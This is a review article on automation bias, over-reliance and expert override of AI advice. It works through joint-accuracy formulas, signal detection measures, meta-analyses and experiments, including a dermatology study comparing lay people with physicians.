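# Automation bias in novices and expert override of AI advice

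## Over-reliance, override and algoactivism: the terms and where they come from

Many organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise people who make the final decision. A program marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a doctor, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge, or ranks job applicants for a recruiter. AI advice means any recommendation, score or diagnosis that a system gives to such a person. The person can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Aviation psychologists, clinical psychologists and sociologists of work have studied these errors largely separately, and each field has used its own terms.

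In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, the same experts estimated again, this time with an AI program's figure for each image.

Take one such image, and suppose the program's figure is 60%. If 60% is right, a pathologist who adopts it shows correct adherence, and one who insists on a different figure commits a detrimental override, also called under-reliance. Now suppose the true figure is 30%. A pathologist who adopts the program's 60% has fallen into detrimental adherence, or over-reliance, while one who rejects it makes a corrective override. An override is any final decision that departs from the advice, so the word alone does not tell us whether the decision was a good one. (Even a corrective override can end badly, since a pathologist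 may reject 60% and settle on 10%.)

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials, sorts every decision into these four outcomes. The shares come out as follows:

| | AI advice correct | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows** | Correct adherence: 54.2% | Detrimental adherence: 15.3% |
| **Person overrides** | Detrimental override: 20.8% | Corrective override: 9.7% |

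About two thirds of the overrides were therefore mistakes, partly because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, which gave these people many more chances to reject it. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the correct advice, so they had some discrimination (the ability to tell correct advice from wrong), though not much.

Discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, differs from a general readiness to follow advice. Appropriate reliance depends on discrimination, because it means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice case by case. Across the experiment's four conditions, the share of correct advice that participants rejected fell from roughly 32% to 23%. The share of wrong advice they rejected also fell, from roughly 44% to 36%, though this second fall was not statistically significant. Participants had become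 more willing to follow advice, but there is little evidence that they had become better at judging which advice to follow. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reports three experiments, similarly recommends that researchers report responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately, because resisting advice helps when the advice is wrong and harms when it is correct.

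When the decision is a number, people can also follow advice partway. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which divides the distance a person moved by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first estimated 30%, saw advice of 60% and settled on 45% moved halfway toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people on average move only about 30% of the way toward outside advice, although general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54% of the way. The weight measures how readily people follow advice, regardless of whether they should.

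It also needs an initial estimate, which not every workplace collects. A human-first workflow provides one, because the person commits to a judgment before seeing the AI advice. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the advice from the start, so nobody can tell afterwards what they would have decided alone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and discount contrary information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection. They distinguished two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts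 it.

One early experiment shows both. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task that 80 undergraduates performed. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate.

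Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Conscious overtrust does not explain these errors, since the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was actually 94%. Although the aid induced new errors, it raised performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those who worked without it.

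Automation bias is easily confused with complacency, which in this literature means insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works. A complacent operator has stopped checking the gauges, while someone with automation bias may see that a gauge contradicts the computer and still follow the computer. Complacency can also mean a general slackness that people would show with or without a machine. *Automation* concludes that such slackness cannot explain at least the omission errors, since students who faced identical events without the aid hardly ever missed them. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention, and reported evidence of both in experts as well as beginners.

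In 1997 the aviation researchers Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underutilization "disuse". They attributed disuse mainly to false alarms, which they blamed on designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 flights, and a warning system catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of flights without a fault. In 1,000 flights it will go off about 11 times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Even a pilot with no pride or professional territory to protect could reasonably learn to ignore the alarms, and would then ignore the real one too.

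Medical researchers adopted the concept of automation bias and narrowed it. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases where a pathologist was right alone and then switched to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice, which the medical literature calls a negative consultation. They found a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. Detrimental adherence is broader because it also includes people who would have been wrong without the advice, so the 7% is not comparable with the 15.3% in the table above.

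The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest recent summary for AI more generally. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the accountability of the person deciding, but they do not list expertise as a factor. They highlight a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had more favorable attitudes toward AI. The finding about effort suggests that people sometimes accept wrong suggestions to save themselves work, which can look like misplaced trust.

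### Clinical judgment, formulas and the broken leg

The study of people who distrust algorithms goes back further, to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast, such as whether a patient will recover. In clinical prediction, a trained person weighs the information in their head, while statistical prediction uses a formula or table fitted to past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and they strongly favored the statistical method. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, this early conclusion has stood up. Meehl's later tally, from a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, covered 136 studies, of which at most 5% favored the clinicians.

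Clinicians raised some serious objections. The personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a group's rate does not transfer to its members. In his view, 80% of delinquents from broken homes could reoffend without any particular one having an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl did not think this justified clinical judgment in general, but he allowed for a special case. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but an acquaintance knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The acquaintance is plainly right to ignore the prediction, because broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula.

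This is a clear example of a corrective override, and defenders of human discretion have relied on it ever since. The override is justified because the fact is certain, it settles the matter, and the formula has no access to it. Most of what a professional knows about a case is less clear-cut. A doctor's sense that a patient is somehow different may reflect a real exception, like the broken leg, or may be noise. Someone who treats every such impression as an exception will discard many correct predictions to correct a few wrong ones.

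Psychologists later used the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgment over an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. The acquaintance who ignores the formula because of the broken leg shows no aversion, since on that evening the acquaintance is the better forecaster. Meehl's comparison concerns whether people or formulas predict better, so measuring aversion requires a separate kind of experiment that tests what people do after seeing the formula's answer.

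### Algoactivism

The third term, "algoactivism", comes from the sociology of work. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) coined it in *Algorithms at Work* for the individual and collective tactics workers use to resist managerial control through algorithms, from ignoring recommendations to organizing, public criticism and legal action. In their account, employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Recommendations are one means of direction, so research on algoactivism overlaps with research on AI advice.

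Algoactivism refers to a motive and a set of tactics, not an error. A clothing chain's buyer who ignores the ordering software to defend professional autonomy may also order better stock. A pathologist who misreads an image and rejects the AI's correct figure has made a detrimental override without resisting anyone. Attributing experts' overrides to algoactivism is a claim about their motives, and counting overrides cannot show whether it is true.

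### Four meanings of expertise

"Expert" and "novice" are no more precise. Some studies go by credential and compare students with licensed professionals, while others count years of experience. Some measure skill, usually as accuracy on the same task without advice, and others ask people how good they are or how confident they feel. These measures are only loosely correlated. For example, a surgeon with 20 years of experience may never have worked with the kind of image used in an experiment.

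Two studies that measure expertise differently can disagree without either being wrong. A comparison of students with specialists covers a wide range of ability, while one that sorts specialists by years of service covers a much narrower range and may find no difference. Skill can also change in ways that credentials and years of service don't reflect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced, although on paper they had slightly more experience by then.

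Self-rated skill is the hardest of the four to interpret, because its relationship to reliance depends on when it is measured. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. During the session with the AI, however, higher confidence accompanied greater reliance, possibly because agreement with the program made people feel surer. A study that measured confidence in only one session could have found either relationship, depending on the session.

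Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision support system contradicted them. This finding doesn't by itself show that novices over-rely, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. Physicians who are often wrong have more reason to give way to a system than those who are usually right, so if the less experienced physicians were also less accurate, both groups may have been behaving sensibly. Judging whether a revision was a mistake requires knowing whether the advice was correct in that case.

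The usual account of human reliance on AI is best treated as a hypothesis with two parts, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that novices are more prone to detrimental adherence, because they cannot check the advice, and experts to detrimental override, because they trust themselves too much. The "theory of technology dominance", which Arnold and colleagues proposed in 1998, gives this part some theoretical support, since it predicts over-reliance among users with little experience of the task. The second is that experts override advice because they want to keep control of their own work.

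The automation bias studies described so far cannot settle even the first part, because Skitka's participants were all undergraduates and Rosbach and colleagues tested only trained pathologists, some of whom switched from correct answers to wrong ones. A proper test has to give novices and experts the same mix of correct and wrong advice and count all four outcomes in each group.

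## How following and overriding advice add up to accuracy

The four outcomes combine into a single number, joint accuracy, which is the share of cases that a person gets right with AI advice. It depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the advice is correct, a the rate at which the person follows correct advice, and c the rate at which the person replaces wrong advice with the right answer. Then

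joint accuracy = pa + (1 − p)c

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with an AI system that is right on 80 of them. The doctor follows 90% of the correct advice, which gives 72 right answers, and corrects 40% of the wrong advice, which gives another 8. The doctor therefore gets 80 scans right, the same number as the AI alone.

The pair beats the AI alone only if joint accuracy exceeds p, which means that

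(1 − p)c > p(1 − a)

The left side is what the person gains through corrective overrides, and the right side is what they lose through detrimental overrides. Detrimental adherence appears on neither side because the AI alone would have made the same error. A person can therefore do harm, compared with the AI alone, only by overriding it. The advice does harm, compared with the person working alone, only when someone who would have been right follows wrong advice.

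Some of the disagreement about whether people trust AI too much or too little comes from this choice of baseline. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the confusion in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. When a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone, that suggests the person relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who count the team's errors often find that most came from accepting wrong recommendations, which they label over-reliance.

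### Why overriding costs more as systems improve

The table below keeps the doctor's habits fixed (a = 0.9 and c = 0.4) and varies only the accuracy of the AI.

| AI accuracy (p) | c needed to beat the AI | Joint accuracy | Difference from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | above 0.15 | 70% | +10 points |
| 75% | above 0.30 | 77.5% | +2.5 points |
| 80% | above 0.40 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | above 0.90 | 85% | −5 points |
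| 95% | impossible | 87.5% | −7.5 points |

If the AI is right 60% of the time, a doctor who follows 90% of its correct advice needs to correct just over 15% of its errors to be more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same doctor would still be less accurate than the AI even after correcting every error. In 1,000 cases, the doctor would reject 95 pieces of correct advice, while the AI would make only 50 errors. For this doctor, correcting every error is no longer enough once the AI's accuracy reaches about 91%.

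Joint accuracy still rises all the way down the table, so a hospital that compared its doctors only with their own earlier results would see steady improvement and miss the shortfall against the AI alone. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes this with the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it. One of its examples is a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans, in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI system about 80%. The article suggests that people override good systems partly because they are responsible for the decision and feel they should contribute to it.

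The calculation assumes that a and c stay the same as the AI improves, but they may not. A doctor who notices that a new system is better may reject less of its correct advice, which would lower a. At p = 0.95, someone who rejects only 2% of correct advice has to correct more than 38% of the errors to beat the AI. But the errors a better system still makes may be the ones people find hardest to spot, which would lower c.

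A high value of a also doesn't show that the advice influenced the person, because a measures only how often the final decision agrees with correct advice. In a yes-or-no task, a person who never looks at the advice and is right 80% of the time will have a = 0.8 and c = 0.8. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matches the advice. The formula gives the right joint accuracy whether or not the advice had any influence.

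### The used-car experiment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives real values for these quantities, and the table near the start of the report shows its four outcomes. The experiment recruited 240 German-speaking adults who had bought or evaluated used cars, and excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high in 16 listings from a German car website. Participants saw photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for each car. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them.

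Three automotive experts independently established the right answer for each listing without seeing the AI advice, and a participant's decision counted as correct if it matched theirs. Since there were only two answers, anyone who rejected wrong advice gave the right one, so every such override adds to joint accuracy.

Participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. Detrimental overrides, which rejected correct advice, made up 20.8% of trials, and corrective overrides, which fixed the AI's errors, made up 9.7%. Joint accuracy was therefore 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%, about 11 points below that of the AI alone. To match the AI while rejecting that much correct advice, participants would have had to correct 83% of its errors, but they corrected 39%.

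These people received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to try hard, and they got no feedback on their answers, so they had no chance to learn. No group worked without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the AI helped them.

The share of advice that people follow is a weak indicator of how accurate they will be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows two thirds of its advice. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong advice, and 33.3% if the person overrides only correct advice. By the same reasoning, the car buyers could have scored anywhere from 44.5% to 94.5% without changing how often they overrode advice. Overriding at random would have given them about 60%, so their choice of which advice to reject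 raised their accuracy by only about four points.

### Discrimination and readiness to follow

The experiment had four conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, or a written explanation, or both.

Participants who saw everything on display followed more of the correct advice than those who saw only the overall verdict (77.4% against 67.8%), but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Their joint accuracy was higher (66.9% against 61.8%), mostly because the advice was correct on three quarters of trials. Following more correct advice added 7.2 points, while overriding less wrong advice subtracted only 2.1. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the richer display helped people judge the advice. If the AI had been right on only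 40% of trials, the same two changes would have reduced joint accuracy by about a point.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate discrimination from readiness to follow. Here the signal is wrong advice. Overriding wrong advice is a hit, and overriding correct advice is a false alarm. Discrimination is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

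where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that a person rejects correct and wrong advice equally often. A person with a d′ of 1 might catch 69% of the wrong advice while rejecting 31% of the correct advice. A separate measure, the criterion, describes how suspicious the advice must look before the person overrides it, so a higher criterion means a greater readiness to follow.

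These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the car buyers who saw only the overall verdict and about 0.38 for those who saw everything. The criterion changed much more, from 0.31 to 0.56. The richer display mainly made people more willing to follow the AI, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reaches the same conclusion through a different analysis.

Under the standard model, people who discriminate this weakly should almost never override an AI that is right 75% of the time. Someone with a d′ of 1 could raise joint accuracy to about 78% by overriding only the roughly 10% of advice that seems most suspect. With a d′ of 2, joint accuracy could reach about 87%. The case for overriding therefore depends on how well a person can tell wrong advice from correct advice, and confidence in their own judgment doesn't make up for doing this poorly.

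People can become more likely to follow advice for a bad reason. In the experiment, the model's readings of the photographs and of the technical details agreed on half the listings. The researchers made the overall advice right 75% of the time whether or not the readings agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice. Even so, when participants could see that the two readings agreed, they followed 80.0% of correct advice, up from 70.8%, and overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Seeing the readings disagree had practically no effect.

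Participants in the experiment completed a questionnaire on car expertise, and those who scored higher were more likely to override wrong advice. This would suggest that they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice only if they did not also override more of the correct advice.

Guo and colleagues separate the two problems in a more general way, starting with cases where the person's own judgment differs from the AI's. In 100 such cases from a yes-or-no task, for example, the image might be clear in 60 and blurred in 40. If the AI is right in 54 of the clear cases and 16 of the blurred ones, the person is right in the other 6 and 24. The ideal policy is to follow the AI on clear images and one's own judgment on blurred ones, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 right answers.

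Two people can fall short of the ideal policy in different ways. One always follows the AI and gets 70 cases right. The other follows it in 60 cases, as often as the ideal policy requires, but chooses those cases at random and gets only 54 right on average. Guo and colleagues call the first person's shortfall a reliance loss, which here comes from following the AI too often, and the second person's a discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The discrimination loss is three times as large in this example (24 cases against 8), yet an observer who counted only how often each person followed the AI would rate the second person higher.

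### When an override can be worth a loss of accuracy

So far every error has counted the same, but in medicine a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 mammograms as clear and is wrong about five of them. A radiologist overrides it on 40 and recalls those patients, two of whom have cancer. The overrides corrected two errors and created 38 new ones, so accuracy fell from 99.5% to 95.9%. But if missing a cancer is as bad as 50 unnecessary recalls, the radiologist prevented as much harm as 100 unnecessary recalls would cause, while causing only 38.

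In general, an override is justified when

q × (cost of following wrong advice) > (1 − q) × (cost of rejecting correct advice)

where q is the probability that the advice in this case is wrong. With the costs above, the radiologist should override a clear verdict whenever the chance of a missed cancer is above about 2%. For the patients called back it was 5%.

The same harms make an override harder to justify when the AI flags a possible cancer. The radiologist should dismiss the alarm only when at least 98% sure that it is false. A single override rate would hide this difference, so a hospital judging its radiologists' overrides needs to count rejected alarms and rejected all-clears separately.

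Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make a similar argument for keeping people involved in radiology and bail decisions even where AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. The argument holds only if those people reduce the rare, serious errors. Guo and colleagues' method can include the seriousness of errors because it measures losses in payoffs instead of counting mistakes. It is best to decide how heavily to weight each kind of error before looking at the results, since someone who chooses the weights afterwards can excuse almost any pattern of overrides.

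### How one habit can produce both errors

People can also improve on an AI's advice when they have relevant information that the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the radiologists' performance improved when they had contextual information that was unavailable to the AI, but not when they had the AI's predictions. Economists call this kind of information private information, and Meehl's acquaintance with the broken leg had it too.

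Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to use such information badly because they average. They make their own estimate, look at the algorithm's, and settle somewhere in between:

final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here w is the weight of advice from the previous section. People keep it roughly constant, even when they have information that the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naïve advice weighting.

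Imagine a shop manager who has to predict how many bottles of lemonade the shop will sell. In an ordinary week the algorithm correctly predicts 100, while the manager guesses 140. In another week there is a street festival that the algorithm has no data on. It predicts 100 again, but the manager correctly expects 200. The manager's errors depend on w as follows:

| Weight on the algorithm (w) | Error in the ordinary week | Error in the festival week |
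|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 bottles | 20 bottles |
| 0.5 | 20 bottles | 50 bottles |
| 0.8 | 8 bottles | 80 bottles |

The manager adjusts a correct prediction too much in the ordinary week and a wrong one too little in the festival week. Changing w reduces one error only by increasing the other. The manager would do better to accept the algorithm's 100 in the ordinary week and add the festival's expected effect to 100 in the festival week.

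Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their account in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, participants could see which factors the algorithm used but not how it combined them. This helped them judge when to depart from its predictions and reduced prediction error by 25%. In the lemonade example, the manager would see that the algorithm uses the season and past sales but not local events, and so would have reason to adjust its figure for the festival but not for a hot July. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and toward departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced error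 by 34%.

These results come from an online forecasting task, and professionals with years of practice may weigh advice differently. Still, the results challenge the idea that over-reliance and under-reliance belong to different kinds of people, because the same manager makes both errors in different weeks through the same habit. They also suggest why the usual account could seem true. If novices gave the algorithm a high weight and experts gave it a low one, novices would mostly follow it too closely and experts would mostly depart from it too far, even though neither group would be adjusting that weight to each case.

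People might give too little weight to AI advice because they distrust the AI or because they overrate their own judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people's overconfidence in their own information explained more of this underweighting than too little confidence in the AI did.

Averaging also goes wrong when the person's information overlaps with the AI's. If a doctor and an AI system both examine the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an X-ray and a blood test. Treating overlapping sources as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a mathematical model of how people combine their own information with AI recommendations. The car buyers may have made this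 mistake too, since the two matching readings that reassured them came from the same model.

### What the pooled experiments show

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, can show how often people and AI systems do better together. They express differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

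The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving AI input. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). On average, then, the researchers found no "synergy", their term for performance above both the person alone and the AI alone.

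The average combined very different results. The pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which shared a participant pool, an interface and an AI accuracy of 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. By the accuracy formula, a joint accuracy of 90% means that participants corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds, even if they never rejected correct advice. People from the same pool could therefore judge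 AI advice well on one task and poorly on another, so their skill at the task seems to matter more than any general attitude toward AI.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same data, suggests that the chance to learn may also affect synergy. Synergy tended to be higher in experiments where participants were told whether their answers were right and were also given AI explanations. These experiments differed from the others in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish that feedback caused the difference.

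The most recent meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is much larger, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI and almost no overlap with their earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of person or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allowed the second comparison. Removing eight experiments with unusual results shrank the loss to −0.20, but it remained statistically significant.

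The new analysis gives less support to the hopeful part of the 2024 result. When the person was stronger than the AI, the 2024 analysis found a gain of 0.46 over the person alone, and therefore over the better of the two. In the new analysis, people with AI clearly outperformed people alone only when the AI was stronger.

AI agents did almost all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, including searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, from a different model family, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. The results also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, so they apply more to working with AI in general than to decisions based on AI advice.

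Neither meta-analysis supports a simple contrast between novices and experts. In the 2024 analysis, experts and non-experts working with AI showed the same loss, −0.23, relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Their gains over people working alone were also nearly the same, at 0.63 and 0.67. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers (people who do short online tasks for pay) gained less from AI than other participants did, but this comparison groups people by how researchers recruited them, and some crowdworkers know a task well.

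Different mistakes can produce the same joint accuracy, so the equal losses in the 2024 analysis don't show that experts and non-experts make the same mistakes. If an AI is right 75% of the time, someone who follows 90% of its correct advice and corrects 20% of its errors will be right in 72.5% of cases. Someone who follows 80% of its correct advice and corrects 50% of its errors will be too. The first person fits the usual picture of a novice and the second that of an expert, but their results would look the same in a meta-analysis of overall performance.

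## Experiments comparing novices with experts

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advice about photographs of skin to 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The preprint appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The study's main conclusion is that wrong advice misled lay people but not physicians, which would support the usual account of novices. The preprint's figures support the claim about lay people much better than the claim about physicians.

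### Lay people judging moles

The members of the public had no medical background. They studied a short tutorial on the signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI program also classified each photograph. Its errors were real, but the researchers chose the photographs so that every participant saw ten correct classifications and two wrong ones.

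Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed only the program's verdict and its confidence in that verdict. The others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the program's verdict, right or wrong, and told it to explain that verdict using the photograph.

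The researchers also assigned people to a human-first or an AI-first order. The human-first group answered, then saw the advice and answered again, while the AI-first group answered with the advice visible, then reconsidered with it hidden. Both groups answered twice, so neither had an extra chance to reflect.

When lay people judged whether moles were melanoma, AI advice raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, still well below the 83.3% that the AI scored alone. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points, while detection of melanoma hardly changed.

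The averages combine large gains and large losses, shown here in percentage points:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language-model explanations produced the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. The gain of 13.4 when the AI was right (ten photographs in twelve) and the loss of 21.1 when it was wrong (two in twelve) average to a net gain of about 7.7. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the net gain would fall to zero at about 61% accuracy, and below that the advice would do harm.

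The gain and the loss were both larger with language-model explanations than with the verdict alone, but neither difference was significant on its own. The gap between the gain and the loss, however, was significantly wider with explanations. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI, and there is no sign that they helped people distinguish its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

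### Were the physicians resilient?

The physicians, who had practiced for an average of six years, had a different and much harder task. They saw a photograph without any patient history and typed their three most likely diagnoses in ranked order, with help from an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed under any of the four displays, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians had relied on their own training.

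But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Lay people with language-model explanations lost 21.1 points, starting from around 70%, or about three tenths of their accuracy. The same proportional loss would have been about 3.5 points for the physicians, which would have been hard to detect because each saw only two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong.

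Over-reliance is also harder to detect in the open-ended task. With only two possible answers, a lay person who abandons a correct answer for the AI's wrong one loses a point. But suppose a patient has Lyme disease, a physician first guesses ringworm, and the AI suggests eczema. Switching to eczema would be detrimental adherence, but it wouldn't change the physician's accuracy because both answers are wrong. Physicians could have done this with most of the AI's errors without lowering their accuracy. Detecting it would require counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but the preprint's analyses only measure whether answers were right.

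The physicians also left much of the correct advice unused. The accuracy figures above cover four main diseases, for which the AI was right on eight photographs out of ten. Even if all the physicians' correct answers came on those eight, they would have put the AI's correct diagnosis first only about 41% of the time. The right diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, so many listed it second or third. A physician who seldom puts the AI's answer first will avoid many of its errors even without recognizing any of them.

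The medical students did the same task as the physicians, so the task cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was 7.3 points lower among people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

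The low scores still make the "deferential" label unreliable. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who never looked at the AI would misdiagnose two out of two photographs of average difficulty 78% of the time, and three out of three 69% of the time, so most such physicians would be labeled deferential. A lay person who was right 70% of the time and ignored the AI would miss both of its errors only 9% of the time. Some of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect the students' weaker diagnoses rather than greater trust in the AI.

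Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department, says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience." The preprint does not show a steady trend. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years, by about 16 points, but those with more than 20 years did not differ detectably from the one-to-three-year group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which AI misled medical experts outside dermatology.

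The physicians gained most from the plain verdict (25.8 points) and least from the language-model explanations (17.7 points), although this difference was not statistically significant. Explanations can help specialists in other settings. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with AI advice alone, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding cancers and recognizing harmless cases.

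### Who deferred most, and whether order mattered

Before they saw any advice, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. Deferential physicians also did worse on their own than other physicians. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Part of this result follows from the definition of deference, because people who are poor at judging moles will more often miss both of the AI's errors, whether or not they follow its advice.

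Lay people who expressed more trust in AI were more often deferential, and so were those who had experience of skin disease. Physicians who solved more of three short reasoning puzzles were less often deferential. In one puzzle, a patch of mold doubles in size every day and covers a loaf of bread in 40 days, and the solver must work out when it covered half the loaf. The tempting answer is 20 days, but the correct answer is 39, so the puzzles partly measure whether people check an answer that comes easily.

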